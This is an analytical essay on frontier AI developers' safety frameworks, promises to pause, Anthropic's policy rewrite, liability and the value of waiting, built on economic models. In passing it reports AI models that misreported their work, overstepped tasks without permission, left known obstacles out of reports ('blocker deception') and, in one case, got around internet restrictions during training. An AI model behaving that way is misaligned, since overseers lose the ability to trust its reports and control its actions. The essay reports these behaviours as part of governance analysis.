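Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The companies did comparatively well at describing how they make go/no-go decisions, where ten of the twelve got at least half marks, but badly at involving anyone independent in those decisions.

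Final authority usually rests with executives. At OpenAI, company leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and it can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, which predates the February 2026 rewrite, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. The reviewers could not tell whether the officer's main job was to make decisions or to challenge them. No other company came close to documenting such a post, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Seven companies also scored zero for internal audit.

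A few companies give somebody else real power. At OpenAI, a committee of the board can review leadership's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. At the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board for frontier AI that includes its general counsel and head of technology risk, although both are still company managers. Anthropic's new policy goes a little further than its old one in one respect. Williams and Freund report that if the company decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

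The wording of the frameworks gives executives still more discretion. Many companies say they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate". Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so somebody at Meta has to judge both what its own models can do and what other companies' models can do. Stelling and colleagues observe that if several companies measure risk against each other this way, one company's lower standards can weaken the others' standards.

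The review covers only published documents, and a company with a vague framework may still be strict in practice. But it does show how little most companies have committed to. In the delegation model's terms, these frameworks mostly give full discretion to the people with the largest stake in a launch.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

If those people cared only about sales, OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, one day before its annual developer conference and, as Asianet Newsable notes, the same day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against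 the risk that the model would press on without permission, and it gave up a release it had planned for October.

The decision is good evidence against the crudest view of developers, but self-interest can explain more of it than it first seems to. Paying customers would have been the first to suffer from a model that misreported its work and overstepped its tasks, sometimes by relying on external tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI had also just advertised GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, and a less obedient successor would have undermined that claim within weeks. The timing was very bad for releasing a model known to overstep its instructions. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's motion for an injunction was pending. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a different model had got around its internet restrictions during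 training, and that stopping the run had taken about two and a half hours.

Withholding the model was also fairly cheap for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and the next day OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. Asianet Newsable reports that the company planned to keep the base model and train it further for later versions, so it did not have to write off most of its investment.

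GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1. The flagship line was therefore only a few weeks late. Meanwhile, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a section to this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

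OpenAI may have fixed the worst of the problem and found the remainder small enough to accept, or it may have become more willing to accept the problem because a rival was about to go public. The comparisons that thezvi quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld model, so they cannot show which explanation is right. If outsiders knew the pass mark for honest reporting, they could check whether it changed between September and November.

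PYMNTS raises a similar doubt about cyberattacks. It reports that OpenAI restricted its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, saying general release was too risky, and two weeks later put models with comparable capabilities on general sale. The reversal was only partial, because OpenAI's plan, quoted by Thezvi, was to offer the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group and give other customers a model that refuses more. The protection against misuse by those other customers depends on how well the refusals hold, and OpenAI had to adjust them after finding that both GPT-6.2 models were worse than before at resisting jailbreaks.

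The September decision suggests that OpenAI's choices still respond to evidence, at least when customers would notice the fault. Under the delegation model, discretion is worth keeping when choices respond in this way. The decision does not show that OpenAI is unbiased, because a moderately biased developer would also withhold a model if the evidence were bad enough. It would be much stronger evidence if a developer withheld a finished, popular and well-behaved model because of a danger only to third parties, but there is no such example.

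### Changing the decider or changing the requirement

A conflict of interest invites two kinds of remedy. One is to give the decision to somebody with less to gain, and the other is to restrict what the present decider may do. With a bias of 0.2, the delegation model allows a rough comparison:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed level of 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Unbiased outsider who has only the developer's word | 0.061 |
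| Developer with full discretion | 0.040 |
| Developer under a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Unbiased outsider whose own evidence removes 75% of the uncertainty | 0.021 |
| Developer with half the bias and full discretion | 0.010 |

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) explains why an unbiased outsider can make worse decisions than the biased developer. The outsider has to ask the developer about the model, and the developer will shade its answer to get a wider release. The outsider knows this and discounts what it hears, so it can believe only very coarse statements. With a bias of 0.2, the developer can credibly report only whether the right level is below or above 0.1. The outsider then chooses 0.05 or 0.55. A developer whose model belongs at exactly 0.1 would like 0.3, which is halfway between those two, so it has no reason to lie about which side the model is on.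 The developer would be tempted to exaggerate in any finer report. The outsider therefore doesn't learn most of what the developer knows, and this does more harm than the developer's bias would have done.

Moving the final decision to a government office or an independent board could therefore make things worse if the new decision-maker relies on the company's own reports. It needs its own evidence, for example from outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to know as much as the developer. An unbiased outsider does better than a developer under a cap once the outsider's own evidence removes about 65% of the uncertainty.

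The outsider may also be biased. An official who expects blame for every disaster but no credit for useful releases might prefer a level that is 0.2 too low. With full knowledge and full discretion, that official would cause the same loss as the developer, 0.040. The remedy would be a floor instead of a cap, such as a requirement to approve any model that meets certain conditions.

Reducing the developer's bias does best in the table, because it keeps all of the developer's knowledge. Liability for harm to third parties would reduce the bias, as would smaller measures such as making safety reviewers' pay independent of the launch. Nobody knows how much any of these measures would reduce it, though, and it is hard to check a company's claim that it has dealt with its conflict of interest. A cap is more modest but works even if the developer's motives don't change. Once the bias is down to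 0.1, adding a cap reduces the loss only from 0.010 to 0.009, so the two remedies are largely substitutes.

The cap keeps this advantage only if it does not depend on the developer's own measurements. Restricting every new flagship model to vetted customers for its first month would limit a biased developer without giving it a reason to bias its tests, but it would also delay safe models for no benefit. Requiring only models above a capability threshold to wait a month would avoid delaying safe models, but the developer would then gain a month of sales by finding that its model is below the threshold. Rewording a requirement of that kind does little good unless someone other than the developer does the measuring.

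## Rules that a developer can rewrite

An independent evaluator can stop a developer from misreading its own threshold, but the developer can still delete a threshold it wrote. Companies adopt most limits on frontier decisions themselves and can drop them on their own, so the value of these limits depends on whether a company will still want them when they apply.

### A promise to pause

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account of this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, building dams is better than letting the houses flood, and people who foresee this will build. The government makes the best choice available at each stage and still ends up with houses and dams it never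 wanted. Its plan was time-inconsistent, meaning that the government had good reason to adopt it but also to abandon it when the time came to carry it out.

A promised pause can have the same structure. Suppose a developer promises to stop training for six months if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. If people believe the promise, it is worth 5 to the developer straight away, because engineers start on the safeguards early, careful researchers are more willing to join, and some rivals copy the policy. There is a 20% chance that the pause will fall due, and pausing would then leave the developer 6 worse off than continuing to train. When it is made, the promise is therefore worth 5 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.8. If the pause falls due, the developer already has the 5, so keeping the promise is worth −6.

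Anyone who can do this arithmetic will expect the developer to keep training, so nobody will believe the announcement and the developer will never get the 5. People will believe the developer only if it would lose more than 6 by breaking the promise, perhaps in customers, staff or political goodwill.

The developer in this example learns nothing new, since it knew from the start what a pause would cost. Suppose it discovers instead that its rivals are so close behind, and so careless, that a pause would cost 30. The promise then had a negative expected value even before the developer knew whether it would have to pause (5 − 0.2 × 30 = −1), so dropping it corrects a mistake. If the cost is below 25, the developer had good reason to make the promise, and dropping it only avoids the cost of keeping it. Outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart, because in both they see a company drop a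 promise that has become expensive.

### Commitment against flexibility

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analyze this dilemma in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They consider a person who plans to save but knows they will be tempted to spend. The person will later learn something relevant that nobody else can verify, such as how badly they need money that year. A strict savings plan would control the temptation but prevent the person from acting on this information.

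A developer dividing its staff between products and safety faces a similar choice. Let *s* be the share of staff who work on safety, and let *θ* be the value of product work, which the company learns only later. When it plans, the company values a division of staff at *θ* ln(1 − *s*) + ln *s*. When it assigns the staff, it values the same division at *θ* ln(1 − *s*) + *β* ln *s*, where *β* is less than 1 because the company now gives the benefits of safety work less weight relative to immediate sales. The best share under the planning valuation is 1/(1 + *θ*), but the company, tempted by immediate sales, chooses *β*/(*β* + *θ*).

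Suppose *β* is 0.8 and *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3.

| Value of product work (*θ*) | Best share for safety, as planned | Share the tempted company chooses | Share under the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 24% | 29% |
| 3 | 25% | 21% | 29% |

The best minimum is 2/7, or about 29%. It affects the company's choice only when *θ* is above 2, and 2/7 is the right share for the average *θ* in those cases, which is 2.5. When *θ* is lower, product work is less pressing, so the company puts more than the minimum into safety and can still use what it knows. When *θ* is 3, the minimum is slightly too high, but lowering it would lose too much in the other cases. The minimum works like the cap in the delegation model, except that the company is limiting its own later choices.

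In this model, a minimum with freedom above it is the best possible arrangement as long as high values of *θ* do not become rare too quickly. If *f* is the probability density of *θ*, the condition is *θf*′(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*) ≥ −(2 − *β*)/(1 − *β*) over the range where the company chooses freely. A uniform density meets this condition easily. If the density falls more steeply than the condition allows, forbidding some choices above the minimum can help. Stronger temptation raises the minimum. When *β* is 0.5, the minimum reaches a third and applies in every case, so the company has no useful freedom left.

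The model assumes that the minimum stays in force. A saver can put money in a pension that pays nothing before a certain age, but a developer's board can usually amend its own policy.

### Anthropic's promise and its replacement

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy that included a promise to pause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The detailed terms were narrower. If a model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and they were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it would pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3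 security was in place. Anthropic expected such restrictions to be needed only rarely.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the policy, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had to publish a new version before it took effect, but there was no minimum notice period and the trust had no veto.

The escape clause about less careful rivals was in a footnote. If a rival's actions posed a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund show that the exception was narrower in 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe.

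The table sets out the main changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Required safeguards are not ready** | Interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training until security is ready | No promise to pause |
| **Models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons** | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
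| **Models that could dramatically speed up AI research** | Security against theft by states, at minimum | Such security is a recommendation for the whole industry |
| **Models that could replace an entry-level researcher** | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
| **Plans for better safeguards** | Anthropic specifies them before a model reaches the threshold | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

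Anthropic also promised regular risk reports on public models and some internal ones. According to Williams and Freund, it will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, and it will try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, without promising to do so.

### The case for dropping the promise

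Anthropic's main argument was that a company pausing alone could hand the lead to less careful rivals, and would then lose influence over the technology and some of its ability to do safety research. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, questioning unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but such ambiguous evidence made a weak case. One company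 might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later thresholds. The research institute RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, objects to binding commitments more generally. As thezvi summarizes his view, companies know too little to choose such commitments wisely and will regret some of them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thinks combining precise thresholds with a threat to halt development set the wrong priorities and distorted incentives and judgment.

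The argument about rivals is good when the pause has no foreseeable end. A promise to wait for security that nobody knows how to build could mean waiting for years, and a competitor a few months behind would overtake the developer in that time. The argument is weaker for pauses of a few weeks, as OpenAI's short delay to its flagship line in the autumn of 2026 suggests. Anthropic, for example, could have dropped the open-ended promise but still promised to pause for up to three months.

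The old footnote already covered cases where a rival was reaching a threshold without safeguards. Version 3.0 gives Anthropic more freedom by also letting it go ahead when it reaches a threshold first, provided it does not have a clear lead.

Williams and Freund point out that a pause might have changed what rivals and governments did, because it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously. This is possible, but if Anthropic's evidence was as ambiguous as the company says, many people would have concluded that Anthropic was overcautious rather than that the technology was dangerous.

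The claim that the commitments distorted effort comes mostly from people inside Anthropic, who are well placed to know but also had a policy change to defend. Anthropic also says that complying with the ASL-3 standard led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. So the promise had benefits of the kind that the number 5 represents in the example. The worst problems came from distant goals that nobody knew how to reach. Replacing them with nearer goals makes sense, but it doesn't follow that missing a goal should no longer delay a model.

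### The critics' case

Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but he objects that Anthropic benefited from a promise it was not going to keep. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not back out later. He also cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, rebuked a skeptic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, says Anthropic also used the commitments to recruit people concerned about safety and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation.

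Hubinger defends himself by saying that he described where the lines were and did not claim they would never move. Thomas concedes more, saying that many employees, including himself, made the commitments sound more ironclad than version 3.0 reflects, and that this showed poor judgment. He accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment, but sees it as an attempt to make regulation more likely.

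There is good evidence that Anthropic's staff encouraged people to rely on the promise, but much less evidence of what people did as a result. Thezvi quotes no count of people who took jobs or held back criticism because of it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had not confirmed his suspicion that it helped to raise money. A careful reader could have found the amendment clause and the footnote, but a company can't expect much credit for such qualifications if its employees scold people for doubting the promise.

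The critics also argue that a commitment is worthless if a company drops it when it becomes expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, recalls only one time an AI company kept an expensive safety promise when it had to pay for it. This overstates the pattern, since Anthropic followed its own framework when it adopted precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI followed its own when it paused jobs in August 2026. These steps cost money, though far less than an open-ended halt would have. They fit the invented example of the pause, in which a developer keeps a promise as long as breaking it would cost more. Such a promise gives some assurance, but less as the pressure to break it grows.

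### Learning or inconvenience

A company would probably give the same reasons for changing a rule whether it had learned that the rule was wrong or merely found it inconvenient, so its stated reasons can't settle which happened. It helps to ask which reasons rest on something the company learned after it wrote the rule. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it says it already expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to provide alone. It learned only later that its thresholds were ambiguous and that governments would move more slowly than it had hoped.

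The timing is more suspicious. Anthropic stressed that it was acting before it reached the higher thresholds, but on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, and version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Crossing it would not necessarily have required a pause, since the main new requirement was a written case about the risks. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material. It therefore avoided less by removing the threshold than the dates suggest.

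According to Thomas, staff had seen drafts similar to version 3.0 for at least three months, and discussion of something like it went back to January 2025. Version 3.0 was therefore probably not a panicked response to Opus 4.6. Some staff had also therefore been discussing a replacement for months when Anthropic repeated its public commitment in May 2025.

A correction should also fit the mistake. If a threshold is ambiguous, a company can define it better or say what to do in doubtful cases, and Anthropic already had a rule for those. Ambiguity is not a reason to let the company continue when a model has clearly crossed the threshold.

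If a company is learning, some of its revisions should place greater demands on it. Anthropic has made some revisions of this kind. It added a weapons threshold in March 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Neither change is likely to burden the company nearly as much as a pause would. Version 2.2 loosened the policy by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard, in the same month that Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. Anthropic explained that models at that level did not warrant such protection. This may be correct, but it would be more convincing if the company had concluded it a year earlier.

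Anthropic seems to have learned something real about its thresholds and then removed more than that lesson required. Any justification for the other removals has to come from competition. In the invented example, a developer that had only discovered its promise was too broad would still be willing to make a less demanding one, so its next promise helps show why it dropped the first. The commitment Anthropic now offers depends largely on its rivals.

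### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Meta's "uniquely enable" test can have the same effect, because once a rival releases a dangerous model, Meta's model may no longer be the only one that enables a given harm.

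These clauses protect a careful company from bearing the burden of safeguards alone, but they can also lead every company to weaken its safeguards after one does. Suppose five developers start with strong safeguards, and each has a 90% chance of keeping them for its own reasons. The chance that all five keep them is 59%. If each relaxes its safeguards as soon as any other does, there is a 41% chance that the whole industry ends up with weaker ones.

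If every developer starts with weaker safeguards and promises to match the others, nobody goes first, even if all five would prefer strong safeguards throughout the industry. Version 3.0 avoids a complete deadlock because Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections regardless and says it will do more if it has a clear lead. But someone has to decide what counts as a clear lead, and a developer can't inspect its rivals' unreleased models or test their security. Thezvi expects that a worse competitor will serve as an excuse to proceed in almost any circumstances.

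The main difficulty is verification. Anthropic concludes in version 3.0 that third parties overseeing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. With reliable inspection, each company could promise to match the others without guessing what they were doing.

### Without an outside enforcer

A developer can still benefit from a rule that it is free to amend. Publishing the rule gives engineers early notice and gives staff grounds to object when another team wants to skip a safeguard. This can work without any threat to stop training. Anthropic hopes its roadmap will have this effect, and by 2 April 2026 it had met two of the goals. It had launched some ambitious security projects and completed an internal report on data retention, so this was not a very hard test. The company had chosen goals it thought it could achieve, and it met these two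 within six weeks.

Publishing a rule also makes it more embarrassing to back out of. Many press reports described version 3.0 as the abandonment of Anthropic's central safety promise, and some people who had trusted the company stopped doing so. Anthropic still launched a public share offering in November. Embarrassment may be enough to protect a safeguard that costs a few percent of revenue, but it is unlikely to sustain a pause that could lose the company its position in the industry.

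A self-imposed minimum is therefore most useful when it is moderately demanding and easy to check. Version 3.0 has the form that Amador, Werning and Angeletos recommend, with ASL-3 protections as the minimum and freedom to do more. But Anthropic set the minimum at what it was already doing, so the minimum requires nothing more as models become more dangerous. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap. Under the old policy, Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. An auditor can count employees much more easily than measure the danger of a model, and a staffing minimum would constrain a company under pressure to ship.

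A waiting period would help too. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. If amendments took effect a year after they were announced, a developer could not use one to escape a six-month pause that had already fallen due. It could change only later obligations, which it would be judging before they fell due. In the invented example, it would keep a promise worth 3.8 and drop one worth −1. The delay would make the developer's promises more credible, but it would sometimes force the developer to complete a pause that it had rightly decided was a mistake.

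A board that can amend the rule can also abolish the waiting period. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, so rewriting it is evidently not difficult. A waiting period would be much more credible if the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve any change that loosened the policy, or if the company were legally required to follow its published policy.

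## Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Writing a developer's limits into law would stop the developer from dropping them when they became expensive, but it would also make a bad limit harder to correct. If a model could cause a catastrophe, some people may accept that drawback in exchange for certainty, for several reasons. Drafting a rule costs little compared with a catastrophe, and a company that causes one may be unable to pay for it. Some harm is irreversible. Reviewers judging a particular model may also have to estimate very small probabilities, which is extremely hard to do well. These are all good reasons for caution, but reviewers can be cautious without a fixed rule.

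### Drafting costs and error rates

In Kaplow's model, frequency matters because it spreads the cost of drafting a rule over many cases. It matters much less when a single case could lead to disaster. If a rule costs $5 million to draft and a disaster would cost $100 billion, the rule pays for itself even if it applies just once, as long as it cuts the chance of disaster by one in 20,000.

The same reasoning justifies spending more on judgment. A developer that might cause a $100 billion disaster can afford a $5 million expert panel for every model. Kaplow's result that important conduct deserves more effort applies to both rules and individual decisions. When the cost of either is trivial compared with the possible harm, the better choice is the one whose mistakes do less damage.

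Suppose that 1% of new models are dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth 1, and releasing a dangerous one causes harm of either 10 or 1,000. (If 1 stands for $100 million, the larger harm is $100 billion.) The table compares three hypothetical ways of deciding by their average loss per model, relative to perfect decisions.

| | Misses | False alarms | Loss if harm is 10 | Loss if harm is 1,000 |
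|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | 10% | 20% | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| **Unbiased judgment** | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| **Judgment biased toward release** | 20% | 1% | 0.03 | 2.01 |

For example, when the harm is 1,000, the rule loses 1% × 10% × 1,000 = 1.00 from dangerous models it lets through and 99% × 20% × 1 = 0.198 from safe models it blocks.

The biased reviewers do best with the smaller harm, because they hardly ever block a useful model, but worst with the larger one. They and the rule perform equally well at a harm of about 188. The unbiased reviewers do better than the rule at every level of harm because they make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

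More generally, let *d* be the share of models that are dangerous. Suppose the rule's false alarm rate is higher than the reviewers' by *F*, and its miss rate is lower by *M*. The rule is better if the harm is greater than

[(1 − *d*)/*d*] × (*F*/*M*).

In the example, the break-even harm is 99 × (0.19/0.10), or about 188. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, it would be about 1,900. If *M* is zero or negative, the formula no longer applies, and the rule's extra false alarms make it worse than judgment however large the harm is. High stakes therefore favor rules over judgment only if the rules miss fewer dangerous models.

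This rule is not very good at either level of harm. If the harm is 10, a developer would lose only 0.10 by releasing every model without looking at it. If the harm is 1,000, it would lose 0.99 by withholding every model, which is less than the 1.20 it loses under the rule. The rule outperforms both policies only when the harm is between 22 and 792. Someone who cites catastrophe to support a rule like this one may instead have an argument for a much stricter rule, or for releasing nothing.

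Bias can also help when the stakes are high. An official who is very afraid of blame might miss only 1% of dangerous models but block 30% of safe ones. With a harm of 1,000, his decisions lose 0.40, which is less than the unbiased reviewers' decisions lose. Reviewers who cared only about the overall result would become stricter as the possible harm increased, and so would sensible drafters. The table keeps error rates fixed for simplicity, but in practice a lot depends on whether the person deciding has any reason to become stricter.

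### Harm that a company cannot pay for

A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have such a reason. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why the threat of lawsuits stops working when the harm is very large. A company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if the company has assets of *y*, and victims would sue with probability *q*, it will minimize

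*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, any further harm makes no difference to what it spends on care.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and every $100 million spent on safety halves that chance. The best amount to spend is about $612 million, which reduces the chance to about one in 7,000. A company with assets of $50 billion that is certain to be sued will spend only $179 million, leaving a chance of about one in 350. The disaster is then 20 times as likely as it should be, because the company can lose only a twentieth of what society can. If there is only an even chance of a lawsuit, the company will spend $79 million. A court could try to compensate for the missing lawsuits by doubling the damages, but the company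 would already be bankrupt and unable to pay the extra.

A frontier developer's valuation overstates what it could pay after a catastrophe, because the valuation depends on expected future sales, many of which would disappear. This is true even of OpenAI, with its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Besides the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) also considers administrative cost and who knows more about the risk. Companies tend to understand their own activities better than a regulator does, which often favors liability. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator can't tell how much harm each company might do, so it requires the same level of care from all of them. That level is right for the average company, too strict for safer ones and too lax for more dangerous ones.

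Using both liability and regulation is usually best. Liability leads companies that could do a lot of harm to take more care than the regulator requires, so the regulator can require somewhat less. But if companies have too few assets for liability to have this effect, it adds nothing, and the regulator should require as much as it would without liability. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies do not. A requirement can then correct for companies underestimating the risk, which liability alone would not do.

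Shavell calls the required level of care a "standard", but it is a rule in Kaplow's sense because the regulator fixes it in advance. Shavell's case for regulation depends on somebody making companies take care before an accident, and a regulator could also do that by using judgment to assess each model.

The distinction is clearer in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (Posner, 2010). Posner thinks that possible catastrophic injury strongly favors control in advance. Even if lawsuits prevented 99% of building collapses and criminal law prevented only 10% of drug offenses, the remaining collapses might do society more harm than the remaining offenses. The most serious injuries are also the hardest to deter, because those who cause them are least likely to be able to pay damages. But Posner calls the association between advance control and rules "loose". The law against selling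 illegal drugs is a clear rule, and governments enforce it almost entirely by punishing people afterwards. They control legal drugs mainly by testing them before sale, and an agency could approve those drugs by applying a fixed pass mark or by weighing each drug's benefits and dangers.

Another way control in advance solves the problem of companies being unable to pay for the harm they cause is by allowing smaller penalties. Posner points out that the right penalty for creating a risk is normally lighter than the right penalty for causing an injury. In the example, a company that spends $179 million on safety instead of $612 million is about $295 million better off, after allowing for its higher expected liability. A $300 million fine that was certain to be imposed would therefore be enough to make the higher spending worthwhile, and a company with $50 billion could easily pay it. California's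 maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low.

Rules make it easier to fine a company for skipping a precaution, because they specify the precaution in advance. But a government could just as well fine any company that releases a model without approval, and let its officials judge whether to approve each model.

The limits of liability weaken the case for leaving decisions to the developer's own judgment. In the comparison of error rates, the biased reviewers missed 20% of dangerous models. If their company can lose no more than its assets, they have no financial reason to miss fewer when the possible harm rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The drafters of a public rule would have a reason to tighten it, and an independent regulator deciding case by case would have a reason to be stricter.

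### The value of waiting

If the owner of a forest clears it for farmland, nobody can restore the original forest later, but if he waits, he can still clear it next year. If he will know by then whether the forest contains something valuable, such as a useful plant, leaving it alone for now is worth more than the forest's average value would suggest, because he can still act on what he learns. The economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

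Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best commitment available today.

A developer that publishes a model's weights faces a choice like the forest owner's, because it cannot recall the copies. Suppose that it can publish now or in six months, and that the model will be out of date a year from now. If the model is safe, it is worth 1 for each six months people can use it. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and publishing a dangerous model does harm of 10 at either date. Six months of study would show for certain whether it is dangerous.

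| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 |
| Never publish | 0 |
| Study the model for six months, then publish if it is safe | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Waiting is better than either publishing now or never publishing, and has a quasi-option value of 0.1. If the developer had to choose today between publishing and never publishing, it should publish.

The result depends on what the developer learns during the six months. If it learned nothing, publishing late would be worth −0.1, and the delay would only waste half the model's useful life. In this example, a study would have to detect at least 90% of dangerous models to justify the wait. Some dangers may also appear only once many people are using a model, so studying it beforehand would not reveal them.

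The case for waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can withdraw a dangerous model after it has done half the harm, releasing the model immediately is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3, which is better than waiting. But withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it, and would be of little use if someone had used it to design a pathogen in the first week.

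Delay can also cause large or irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of a government that waits for better climate science. It avoids spending money it could not recover, but allows warming it may be unable to reverse. A developer that withholds a safe model may delay a medical treatment, or give criminals time to find software flaws that the model would have found first. In the publication example, the developer should publish now if the delay has more than a 1% chance of causing an additional loss of 10.

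It is hard to say how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD reports that a study of forests in Costa Rica found that it mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. But in a survey about water quality at a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what people would otherwise have paid for an improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents, and neither case is much like a frontier model. Still, the Costa Rican result suggests that a developer should worry about its basic estimates of danger and benefit before the value of waiting.

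Even where waiting is clearly right, that doesn't mean a rule should decide what happens next. A plan to study every model for six months and publish only the safe ones gets the full 0.9, whether it is written down as a conditional rule or reviewers follow it without writing it down.

A rule is useful here if the reviewers would be too impatient. Suppose the developer gets all the benefit of publishing but expects to bear only half the harm. Publishing now is then worth 1.3 to the developer and waiting only 0.9, so it will publish now. It will do the same whenever it expects to bear less than 90% of the harm. This conflict of interest is a good reason to require a waiting period, but an independent reviewer could impose the same wait.

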